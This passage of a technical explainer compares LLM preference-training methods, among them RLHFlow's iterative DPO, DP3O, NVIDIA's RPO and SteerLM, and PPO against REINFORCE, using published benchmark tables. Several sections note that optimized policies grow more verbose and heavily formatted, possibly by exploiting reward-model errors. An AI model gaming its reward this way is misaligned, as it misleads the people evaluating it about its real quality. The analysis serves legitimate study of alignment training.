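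The beta version has better evidence from people. Nexusflow announced that month that it ranked 13th overall on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and first among models with 7 billion parameters. It was ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. These votes don't depend on GPT-4, but they rate the finished model, so they don't show how much of the result came from the training method rather than the base model or the reward model.

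### Why RLHFlow set PPO aside

Two months later, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose iterative DPO instead in *RLHF Workflow*. The team, from Salesforce and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, wanted a recipe that people with limited hardware could reproduce. They objected that getting the best out of PPO takes extensive tuning and careful low-level coding, and that each trial run on a language model takes a lot of compute. PPO's four models also take up a lot of memory, as the RAFT experiments had shown in 2023.

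The RLHFlow team did not run PPO and left it for future work, so its paper has no evidence that DPO gives better results. The team also points out that its theory would allow PPO in place of DPO, since each round needs only a method that approximately solves the KL-penalized objective.

The RLHFlow researchers kept RAFT's sampling step but did not return to the full method. Their new recipe pairs the best answer with the worst and trains on the pair with DPO.

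The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct into a reward model using ten public preference datasets with about 849,000 pairs in total. People labeled roughly a third of the pairs, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 labeled the rest. The largest dataset, UltraFeedback, supplied 340,000. The team also trained a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts which is better. On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the right answer from a pair, the preference model did about as well as the reward model in chat and safety and much better in reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%).

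The team used the reward model anyway. It can rank 16 answers by scoring each one once, while a model that compares pairs needs many more passes for a full ranking. A single score is also easy to adjust, for instance by subtracting a length penalty.

### The exploration argument

Offline DPO trains on preference pairs collected before training begins. The team argues against it because training can move a policy far from its starting point. In one of Anthropic's experiments with PPO, the trained policy made its answers on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as probable as the starting model did. A dataset sampled from the starting model would almost never contain such answers, so DPO learns nothing about how good they are. Sampling new pairs from the latest policy in each round gradually adds these answers to the training data.

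The team also had a theory of which new pairs to collect. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of d features of an answer, collected in a vector φ(x, y), and that the weights are unknown. A comparison between two answers then gives information only about the features on which they differ. If every past pair differed in politeness and was equally correct, a thousand more such pairs would reveal nothing about the value of correctness. The theory measures the information in a comparison between two policies π¹ and π² as

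$$\Gamma = c\,\Big\| \mathbb{E}_{\pi^1}\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^2}\phi(x,y) \Big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where c is a constant and Σ sums up the feature differences in all earlier pairs. The Σ⁻¹ makes a difference count for more if earlier pairs rarely covered that direction.

Each round therefore uses two policies. The main policy is the best one given all the data so far. The other, which the team calls the enhancer, is meant to produce answers that differ informatively from the main policy's while staying within a moderate KL divergence of it. With this exploration, the number of rounds needed to find a near-optimal policy grows roughly in proportion to d.

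Nobody can compute Γ for a real language model, so developers need another way to produce two different but related policies. Anthropic used checkpoints from different points in a training run, and Llama 2's team varied the temperature. RLHFlow uses best-of-n and worst-of-n sampling from the same policy, which makes the two answers as different as possible in reward while keeping the KL divergence from the policy below the bound of log n − (n − 1)/n derived earlier.

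The theory calls for the most informative comparisons, whereas RLHFlow's substitute, the best and worst of n answers, is the pair whose order the reward model is most certain about. The theorem also assumes that each new round gets labels based on the true preferences. In RLHFlow a fixed reward model labels every pair, so new rounds train the policy on answers it hasn't tried before but can't correct the reward model's mistakes. Llama 2 collected new human comparisons for its rounds, so they could do both.

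Later work tried adding an SFT term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss as another way to explore. Llama 3 used the same term, but to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling.

### The recipe, and how many samples it used

The team first ran its own SFT on the base Llama 3 8B model with public instruction data. It then used 60,000 prompts in three rounds of 20,000, each of which went as follows:

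1. The current policy samples several answers to each prompt, half of them at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7.
2. The reward model scores the answers.
3. The best and the worst answer become a preference pair, unless they are identical.
4. DPO trains for two epochs on the pairs from all rounds so far, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and the original SFT model as the reference.

The answers in the first round come from the SFT model. In each later round, the team continued from the previous round's weights instead of restarting from the SFT model, which halved the training time without any visible loss in performance. The SFT model remained the reference throughout, so the penalty applied to the total distance the policy had moved. If each round had used the previous round's model as its reference, the policy could have drifted a little further every time.

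The paper is inconsistent about the number of samples. In one place it sets n = 8 and describes best-of-8 and worst-of-8 policies, and in another it gives 16 responses to each prompt per round. Generating eight answers at each of the two temperatures would reconcile the figures, but the paper's algorithm divides n between the temperatures, so 16 responses would mean n = 16. Reproducing the recipe therefore requires either 480,000 or 960,000 answers in total. Each round is also more selective at n = 16, where the KL bound for best-of-n is 1.84 nats, compared with 1.20 at n = 8.

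### What iterating added to DPO

The evaluation used MT-Bench and two newer benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so its win rates are much lower than those in Starling's table. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

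| Model | Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, 8B | SFT | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| RLHFlow, 8B | offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| RLHFlow, 8B | iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (January 2024), 7B | SFT | 15.6 | 7.8 | not reported |
| Starling-7B-beta | PPO | 25.8 | 8.12 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | rejection sampling, DPO and PPO | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |

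Iterative DPO beat offline DPO on all three benchmarks, but offline DPO had already produced most of the improvement over SFT: 58% of it on AlpacaEval 2, 62% on MT-Bench and 71% on Arena-Hard.

It is unclear how much of the remainder came from iterating, because the two runs differed in other ways. The offline baseline trained for one epoch on Nectar. The iterative model trained on different prompts, for two epochs per round, with labels from a reward model trained on ten datasets, so it drew on a broader set of preferences as well as fresh samples. The offline run is close to what the Starling team would have got by running DPO on its own data. It ended up near Starling-7B-beta on every benchmark, though the two models come from different base models.

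The table doesn't show whether PPO or iterative DPO is better either. RLHFlow's iterative DPO model scored 5.5 points higher than Starling-7B-beta on AlpacaEval 2, but Starling's base model is older and its team used a different SFT model and reward model. Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model has the same base model as RLHFlow's and scored lower on all three benchmarks, but Meta trained it for much more than these chat benchmarks.

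The iterative model scored close to or above the SFT model on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. Accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose from 74.2% to 80.7%, while scores on the two coding benchmarks fell by 0.6 and 1.5 points. The team thinks the model had already gained these abilities in pretraining and SFT, and that DPO helped it use them.

Two remarks in the paper show how loosely such scores reflect quality. One run scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but its results on the academic tests dropped significantly. The team released a lower-scoring model instead, after people had judged answers to some randomly chosen prompts. The released model also scored 37.2 on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 31.3 under another configuration of the GPT-4 judge, a difference of 5.9 points, or two-thirds of the gap between offline and iterative DPO.

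### Length and the choice of reward model

The iterative model wrote much longer answers than the SFT model. Its reward model had only a slight liking for length, with an average correlation of 0.06 between length and score among answers to the same prompt. But selecting the best and worst of many answers in every round amplifies even a slight bias. To counter it, the team trained another model with a penalty in the reward,

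$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.001\,|y|,$$

where |y| is the number of characters in the answer. An extra 1,000 characters cost one point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that much longer ranks higher only if the reward model expects a judge to prefer it more than 73% of the time.

A third run replaced the reward model with UltraRM-13B, an older public model. Its scores correlate more strongly with response length (0.19), and it is much less accurate on reasoning (62.4% against 86.4% on RewardBench).

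| Reward used in iterative DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 |
| The same, with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 |

The penalty shortened answers by 42% and raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by nearly seven points, but it lowered the Arena-Hard score by seven points. Arena-Hard had no correction for length at the time, and Dong and colleagues suspect that it favors verbose answers. The UltraRM run supports this, since that model wrote the longest answers and beat the concise model on Arena-Hard but scored far lower on AlpacaEval 2.

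On Arena-Hard, the concise iterative model scored 22.1, no better than offline DPO at 22.4, so much of the iterative model's lead on that benchmark may come from length. On AlpacaEval 2, where length counts for less, the concise model was 15.6 points ahead of offline DPO, so that lead must have another source, probably formatting in part. In side-by-side comparisons, the team found that the iterative model used more bullet points, bold type and numbered steps, which it considers a key reason for the higher win rates. Asked about gremolata, an Italian garnish, the offline model wrote a single paragraph, while the iterative model listed the ingredients and then gave instructions.

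With UltraRM as the reward model, three rounds of iterative DPO scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval 2, below the 22.5 of offline DPO on Nectar. The team saw lower training loss with UltraRM than with its own reward model and suggests that UltraRM's signals were more consistent and easier to learn. But a simple preference for long answers would also be easy to learn, so a low DPO loss doesn't show that the policy is learning the right thing.

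### Offline against iterative DPO on equal data

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, September 2026) removed the difference in data that confounds RLHFlow's comparison. Several groups had found that iterative DPO did better than offline DPO even when the reward model learned from the same pairs that offline DPO used. The paper started from this result, which is puzzling because such a reward model can't contain more information about preferences than those pairs do. Labeling new samples with it should therefore add nothing that offline DPO couldn't get directly.

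The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model on single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF and used it to relabel the pairs, so that they knew the true preferences exactly. The training set had about 4,700 prompts. The policies and the reward model for iterative DPO all started as copies of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The researchers trained that reward model on the same pairs as offline DPO. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts with eight sampled answers per prompt. The researchers then used the gold model to compare the policies' answers with the starting model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset.

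The study also tested a compromise that Zhang and colleagues call DP3O. It generates no new answers. A reward model fitted to the dataset estimates, for each pair, the probability p̂ that a judge would prefer the chosen answer, and the policy trains toward that probability instead of toward certainty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[(1-\alpha)\hat p + \alpha\big]\log p_\theta - (1-\alpha)(1-\hat p)\log(1-p_\theta).$$

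Here p_θ is the probability implied by the policy's log-ratios, which is the quantity inside the logarithm of the DPO loss. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. In the bread example, D beats B with a probability of 60%, but ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin between them as if D were certainly better. With α = 0, DP3O stops widening the margin when it implies 60%.

The table gives each method's average win rate, in percent, with accurate labels and with 30% or 45% of the labels flipped at random.

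| Method | Accurate labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With accurate labels, iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 9.4 points and took nearly three times as long. It was still slightly behind after two rounds and moved ahead only in the third.

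Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the separate reward model. They also used the DPO-trained policy as a judge, computing its preferences from its log-ratios. The reward model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than the policy did and was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 sampled answers. They argue that the reward model has less room to memorize because its output layer has one weight for each of the d numbers in the network's final representation, while the policy's has d weights for every token in the vocabulary. When they flipped labels at random, the policy could memorize the random labels but the reward model could not. This agrees with the RLHFlow paper's conjecture that reward models generalize better than policies.

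So the reward model adds no information about preferences but extracts the available information better. DP3O tests how much this explains, because it uses the reward model without new samples. It closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's, which is generous given a difference of nearly five points. The rest of the gap presumably comes from training on the policy's own answers, as the exploration argument predicts.

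Iterative DPO performed worst under heavy noise. With 45% of the labels flipped, the fitted reward model was barely informative, and each round of optimizing for it made the policy worse, until the win rate fell to 11.3%. The noise also hurt offline DPO, but it ended at 37.6% because it trained on the bad labels in only one round. At 30% noise, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, though DP3O beat both.

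These are small models, and the judge is the same gold model that produced the labels, so the sizes of the gaps won't carry over to a large chat model. In a larger test with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, DP3O scored only 1 to 2.5 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. But the collapse under noise is consistent with the UltraRM-13B run in the RLHFlow ablation, where three rounds of iterative DPO with a weaker reward model scored slightly below offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

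## What did NVIDIA's Nemotron teams choose, and what did their comparisons show?

In June 2024 NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B, a chat model that its researchers had trained with DPO and then with their own variant of it. We can't tell from RLHFlow's scores whether PPO or iterative DPO works better, but NVIDIA researchers came closer to a fair test in two papers that year. In each, they trained one 70-billion-parameter model with several methods and published the scores side by side. In the October paper, REINFORCE beat PPO and DPO by a wide margin. By the end of 2025 NVIDIA was running online reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

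### A reward model with an absolute scale

Language models generated more than 98% of Nemotron-4's post-training data, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). People supplied only about 20,000 examples, whereas Meta had collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Half of the human examples went into SFT. The other half became HelpSteer2, a dataset of prompts with two answers each, in which annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

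NVIDIA's reward model learned to predict the five ratings by minimizing the squared error, and the team combined the predictions into one score with a weighted sum. Developers can compare these scores across prompts because a helpfulness rating of 4 means a perfectly helpful answer whatever the prompt, whereas the scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The team also found that regression models like this one were better at separating helpfulness from length.

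Comparable scores let the team filter SFT data by a threshold. A language model wrote each training dialogue with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and the team discarded dialogues that scored too low. This resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but best-of-n keeps an answer to every prompt. A threshold drops some prompts altogether, and hard prompts are more likely to be dropped. The team's own data contain a sign of this. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, got higher average helpfulness scores on synthetic prompts than on real user requests, and the team inferred that the real requests were harder.

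Mixtral also generated the first batch of training data. The team trained an early checkpoint of the 340-billion-parameter model on that batch, found that the trained model was better than Mixtral, and used it to generate the next batch. The team concluded that a student model can surpass its teacher. This doesn't contradict the limit on one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which applies to a model that learns from its own samples. Here each student started from a stronger pretrained model than its teacher did.

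### Two stages of SFT, then DPO

The Nemotron-4 team split SFT into two stages, whereas developers usually run it on one mixture of tasks. The team had found that learning several behaviors at once could create conflicts, especially in coding, where changing the proportions of the mixture didn't help. The model first trained on about 800,000 synthetic coding examples, then for three epochs on 200,000 examples of all kinds. The second dataset also included 2% of the first stage's code examples so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned from them.

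The team then ran DPO on 160,000 preference pairs. As Meta had found with Llama 3, the probabilities of both answers fell as the gap between them widened, even when the chosen answer was good. Long training also caused overfitting, and a gain on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another, such as MMLU. Like Meta, the team added an SFT term on the chosen answer to keep the policy close to the preference data, which mattered more here because other models had written the answers. The SFT term could also train the policy to imitate poor answers, so when there was no known solution to check against, the team used the reward model to keep only pairs with a high-quality chosen answer.

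The team searched SFT weights between 0.00001 and 0.001, far below Llama 3's 0.2, but its β was also small, between 0.0003 and 0.003. At β = 0.003, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers would have to move 333 nats apart for the margin in the DPO loss to reach 1, and that would lower the pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.27. A penalty this weak hardly restrains the policy, so the single epoch and the low learning rate probably did more to limit its movement.

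### What RPO does with the size of the reward gap

The reward model labeled most of the preference pairs, which creates a problem for DPO. When several people judge a close pair, their preferences split, and the mixed labels limit how far DPO widens the margin between the two answers. A reward model labels the same pair the same way every time, so its labels set no such limit. As a result, the team observed overfitting, and it saw DPO make the policy "unlearn" good answers that had lost only narrowly.

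Its remedy was reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). Let a be the margin that already appears in the DPO loss, and b the gap between the two reward-model scores:

$$a = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}, \qquad b = \eta\,\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

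RPO makes a match b by minimizing a distance between them. The distance that the team used is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(b) is the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer, and σ(a) is the policy's implied probability of the same preference. The loss is the KL divergence between these two probabilities, so it is zero when they are equal. When the reward gap is very large, σ(b) approaches 1 and the RPO loss approaches the DPO loss.

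In the bread example, D scores 0.4 more than B and 3.9 more than F. At the start of training, DPO pushes both pairs apart with the same weight of 0.5. RPO gives D and F nearly the same weight, 0.48, but gives D and B only 0.10. With β = 0.1, RPO stops pushing D and B apart once D's log-ratio is 4 nats above B's, and stops pushing D and F apart once it is 39 nats above F's. If the policy overshoots, RPO pulls the answers back together. Zhang and colleagues' DP3O has the same gradient when its α is zero, though it gets the preference probabilities from a reward model fitted to human-labeled pairs.

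RPO has the same target as PPO but works from existing answers. If it fitted every possible pair exactly, the policy would maximize the KL-penalized objective that PPO is trained to maximize. Like PPO, RPO is sensitive to the scale of the reward. The team fixed η at 1, which treats an answer scoring one point higher than another as having a 73% chance of winning, but regression reward models aren't trained to give a point that meaning. The team did tune β, over a range from 0.001 to 1.

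RPO started from the DPO checkpoint, which also served as the reference model. The team filtered the chosen answers less strictly, which increased the dataset to 300,000 pairs, and lowered the SFT weight to 0.00001. It ran three iterations, each using the previous checkpoint as both starting point and reference, whereas RLHFlow kept the SFT model as its reference throughout. Moving the reference loosens the penalty, because an exact iteration multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Three iterations therefore multiply it by a factor proportional to e^(3r/β), the same as one iteration with β cut to a third.

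### Scores after each stage

The team evaluated the model after every stage. For MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses using a corrected set of reference answers, since 13 of the original 30 were wrong. These scores are about 0.8 points lower than scores on the original version, so they aren't comparable with those in Starling's table.

| Stage | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | IFEval, all instructions met |
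|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code SFT | 6.79 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 46.4 |
| General SFT | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, iteration 1 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, iteration 2 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, iteration 3 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

DPO barely changed the scores in the table. Its largest gain was 0.6 points, and MT-Bench fell slightly. The first RPO iteration then raised every score, including IFEval by 16.5 points. Later iterations had mixed results, with HumanEval dropping in the second and MT-Bench in the third.

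The new loss can't be credited with the whole jump, because RPO also had nearly twice as many pairs as DPO, a looser filter, a smaller SFT weight and a starting model that had already been through DPO. The team didn't run DPO on the larger dataset for comparison. The training prompts also help explain the IFEval gain. The team wrote instruction-following prompts using the IFEval paper's templates for checkable instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, and used a program to decide which answers had complied. Training on the benchmark's own kinds of instruction should raise the score under any sensible preference loss. The prompts also included GSM8K's training problems.

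On MT-Bench, where the judge grades general chat, general SFT raised the score by 1.20 points to 7.99, and DPO and three iterations of RPO together added another 0.23.

### DPO, PPO and SteerLM from the same SFT data

The first side-by-side test appeared the same month, in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The team fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on about 100,000 conversations, 93% of them synthetic, and then compared ways to improve the resulting model. Their reward model, also built on Llama 3 70B, predicted the five HelpSteer2 ratings.

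- *DPO* trained on 7,221 of the human-rated pairs, with the more helpful answer as the chosen one. Pairs with equal ratings dropped out.
- Iterative DPO took the DPO model, sampled 10 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. It ran for one additional round.
- PPO trained on the HelpSteer2 prompts for 64 steps of 128 answers. That comes to at most 8,192 answers, about 4% of the number that iterative DPO used.
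- *SteerLM* is a form of SFT in which the prompt comes with target ratings. The reward model rates every answer in the SFT data, and the model learns to write an answer that fits the ratings it sees. At test time the user asks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence of 4, with moderate complexity and verbosity.

SteerLM discards no answers, since a poor one also teaches the model something if its label marks it as poor. But nothing forces the trained model to hit the ratings that it gets. SteerLM 2.0 therefore adds a correction. The SteerLM model samples 10 answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a weight w, which is high if the reward model gives the answer the target ratings. The weights add up to 1. The update follows

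$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} (w_i - b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid a, x),$$

where a now stands for the target ratings and b is a baseline that starts at 0.1 for every answer. Training raises the probability of answers with above-average weights and lowers that of the rest. If one answer had all the weight and there were no baseline, this would be rejection-sampling fine-tuning with n = 10. SteerLM 2.0 is the closest that either of NVIDIA's comparisons came to testing that method.

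| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two iterations | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 0.618 | 34.4 | 41.1 |

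Each family of methods did best on at least one benchmark, and Wang and colleagues suggest reasons for these results. DPO did best on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true statements over popular falsehoods. They attribute this to the HelpSteer2 ratings, in which helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so the preferred answer was usually the correct one. PPO did worst there, perhaps because the HelpSteer2 prompts contain few multiple-choice questions and the policy drifted. They attribute SteerLM's MT-Bench score to its comparison of ten similar answers at a time, which teaches the model to detect small failures on prompts with many requirements.

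These explanations may be right, but several of the differences are too small to need explaining. The 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 2.4 points either way, which covers most of the spread between methods. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and only PPO scored above the SFT model. The MT-Bench results are also biased in the methods' favor because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which checkpoints to evaluate. PPO's lower score on TruthfulQA is the clearest effect in the table.

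The choice of SFT data mattered far more than the choice of method. A model fine-tuned on Open Assistant, an older crowdsourced dataset, scored 6.75 on MT-Bench. Switching to the synthetic conversations raised the score by 1.21 points, about four times the further gain from the best preference method.

### REINFORCE against PPO

In October, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reported a test with a clearer winner. Annotators had also compared the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed or had no overall preference, leaving 6,766 for training.

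With ratings and comparisons of the same answers, they could test whether a regression model or a Bradley–Terry model makes the better reward model. The two came out nearly even on RewardBench, at 93.0 and 92.7. The Bradley–Terry model needed a new loss to get that far. Llama 2's team had put the strength of the preference m inside the sigmoid as a margin, and here the researchers multiplied the loss by it:

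$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The scaled loss treats a strong preference like a repeated one. When a model correctly scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one and the annotators' preference was strong (m = 3), the loss is 2.13 under the margin loss and 0.94 under the scaled loss. Starting the Bradley–Terry model from the regression model's weights raised the score to 93.7. Extrapolating the weights further in the direction they moved during Bradley–Terry training raised it to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard on October 1.

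The starting policy was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained with rounds of rejection sampling and DPO, so the experiment measured the effect of further training. The DPO runs used the human-labeled pairs, and one run used the scaled loss. The PPO and REINFORCE runs used the new reward model.

REINFORCE here was the leave-one-out version, RLOO, that Ahmadian and colleagues had recommended. With k answers to a prompt, the advantage of answer i, whose reward is R_i, is

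$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

Suppose that the policy had written only answers A to D to the bread prompt, so that k = 4, as in the experiment. D scores 2.1 and the other three average 0.37, so D's advantage is +1.73. C scores −0.9 and the other three average 1.37, so C's advantage is −2.27. PPO would need its critic to predict these averages.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Mean answer length (characters) | Training cost (node-hours) |
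|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 | – |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 | 16 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 | 16 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 | 50 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 | 64 |

A node-hour here is one hour on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. NVIDIA released the model trained with REINFORCE as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, it scored above GPT-4o (79.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.2), and it improved on the starting model by ten times as much as PPO did.

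Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO did worse than REINFORCE because of its critic. A learned critic can be biased and unstable, while the leave-one-out average that REINFORCE uses is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected reward. Their reward curves fit this explanation, since REINFORCE reached much higher rewards than PPO. But REINFORCE also drew four times as many answers in each training step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

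The new reward model may have made the critic's task harder. Its scores on RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a Bradley–Terry model can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt. The leave-one-out average removes that constant exactly, because it is computed from answers to the same prompt, but a critic has to learn it. The June paper had raised these offsets as a problem for training policies with Bradley–Terry models. The offsets can't be PPO's only problem, because PPO did no better with the older regression model, which has no such offsets but is less accurate.

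Poor tuning is less likely to explain PPO's loss here than in the RAFT experiments. The researchers found PPO more sensitive to its settings, so they searched 75 combinations for it (five learning rates, five KL coefficients and three batch sizes), compared with eight for REINFORCE and six for DPO. They also ran PPO in two rounds and saved a checkpoint every two steps to guard against its instability.

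### How much of the REINFORCE gain is real?

REINFORCE's answers were 27% longer than the starting model's, and Arena-Hard didn't correct for length. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.06, and annotators were told to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. DPO on the same annotators' preferences shortened the answers. So the extra length came from optimizing against the reward model, and some of it could come from exploiting an error in that model. The researchers note that the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score also rose by 19.5 points, which length alone can't easily explain.

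Scores on ability tests barely changed from the starting model to the REINFORCE model. MMLU went from 82.2 to 82.4, GSM8K from 91.6 to 90.9 and HumanEval from 80.5 to 83.5. More than half of the Arena-Hard prompts concern coding, yet the Arena-Hard score rose 29 points while HumanEval rose only 3, which suggests that REINFORCE mostly changed how the model presents its answers. Presentation can also affect correctness, as in one example where the REINFORCE model was the only one tested that correctly counted the r's in "strawberry", which it did by writing the word out letter by letter.

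GPT-4 Turbo judged all three chat benchmarks. Wang and colleagues caution that it is generally considered weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may not be able to assess answers at their level, so they don't claim that their model matches those systems in general use.

PPO's results also depended on the reward model. When the researchers ran PPO with the June reward model, which scores 88.8 on RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 43.8 to 38.2 and Arena-Hard from 58.6 to 49.3, which is worse than DPO on the October preference pairs. In these experiments, PPO beat DPO when both used the same generation of annotations, but lost when its reward model was one generation older.

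### What NVIDIA's comparisons can and can't settle

In the October paper, every run starts from the same weights and is evaluated on the same tests, and the researchers publish their search grids and the compute they used. Llama 2's V5 chart, Starling's model card and the RLHFlow tables don't show how much of a score comes from the base model, the data or the extra training, so they can't support the October paper's main finding. On one strong chat model, with one good reward model, the choice between two online algorithms made a much bigger difference than the choice between DPO and PPO.

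These comparisons give weaker support for the researchers' conclusion that online training itself is what matters. The DPO runs never used the reward model. They learned from 6,766 pairs of answers, nearly all written by NVIDIA's own models and Mixtral, while PPO and REINFORCE learned from new answers that Llama generated and a reward model graded. Zhang and colleagues later attributed about half of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO to the reward model alone. An iterative DPO run with the October reward model would have separated the effect of online training from that of the reward model. The June paper included iterative DPO, and the added round hardly helped, but that paper used a weaker reward model and had no REINFORCE run for comparison.

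Neither paper includes RPO, so neither compares NVIDIA's own algorithm with PPO or REINFORCE under equal conditions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also missing, although it would have taken the least work to add because the researchers already had a policy, a reward model and an SFT pipeline. They did use best-of-n sampling to prepare the data. About 29% of the HelpSteer2 prompts are multi-turn conversations, and license restrictions kept the researchers from using ChatGPT's original replies in them. An NVIDIA model wrote 16 candidates for each missing reply, and the researchers kept the one with the best average rank under three scorers. They used the chosen replies only as part of the prompts, not as training targets.

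### The reasoning models of 2025

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025), published in May, describes reasoning models with 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters, which NVIDIA derived from Llama 3.1 and 3.3. To build SFT data for general chat prompts, the team sampled several answers from DeepSeek-R1 and used the October reward model for rejection sampling. For the mode in which the models reply without visible reasoning, the REINFORCE-trained model of 2024 generated the answers to general prompts.

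Reward-model selection had become a small part of the recipe. The SFT dataset has about 33 million examples, of which 66.8% are math, 30.6% are code, and only 8,574 are chat answers with reasoning. For each math problem, the team drew 16 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and 64 from a smaller Qwen model, then discarded those that didn't match the known answer. When no answer was available, the team used the most common one among the samples. Xiong and colleagues tested this kind of selection in their 2025 retest of RAFT, but NVIDIA's samples came from other models and its policy learned from them only once.

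SFT on a teacher's best answers can't easily take a student that starts out weaker beyond the teacher. The Llama-Nemotron team gives this as the reason for its next stage, large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, which it calls crucial for surpassing the teacher. A short alignment phase for instruction following and human preference came last. NVIDIA thus kept its staged order of 2024, but now focused mainly on reasoning and left general chat quality to the final stage.

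### One large mixture, then a reward model

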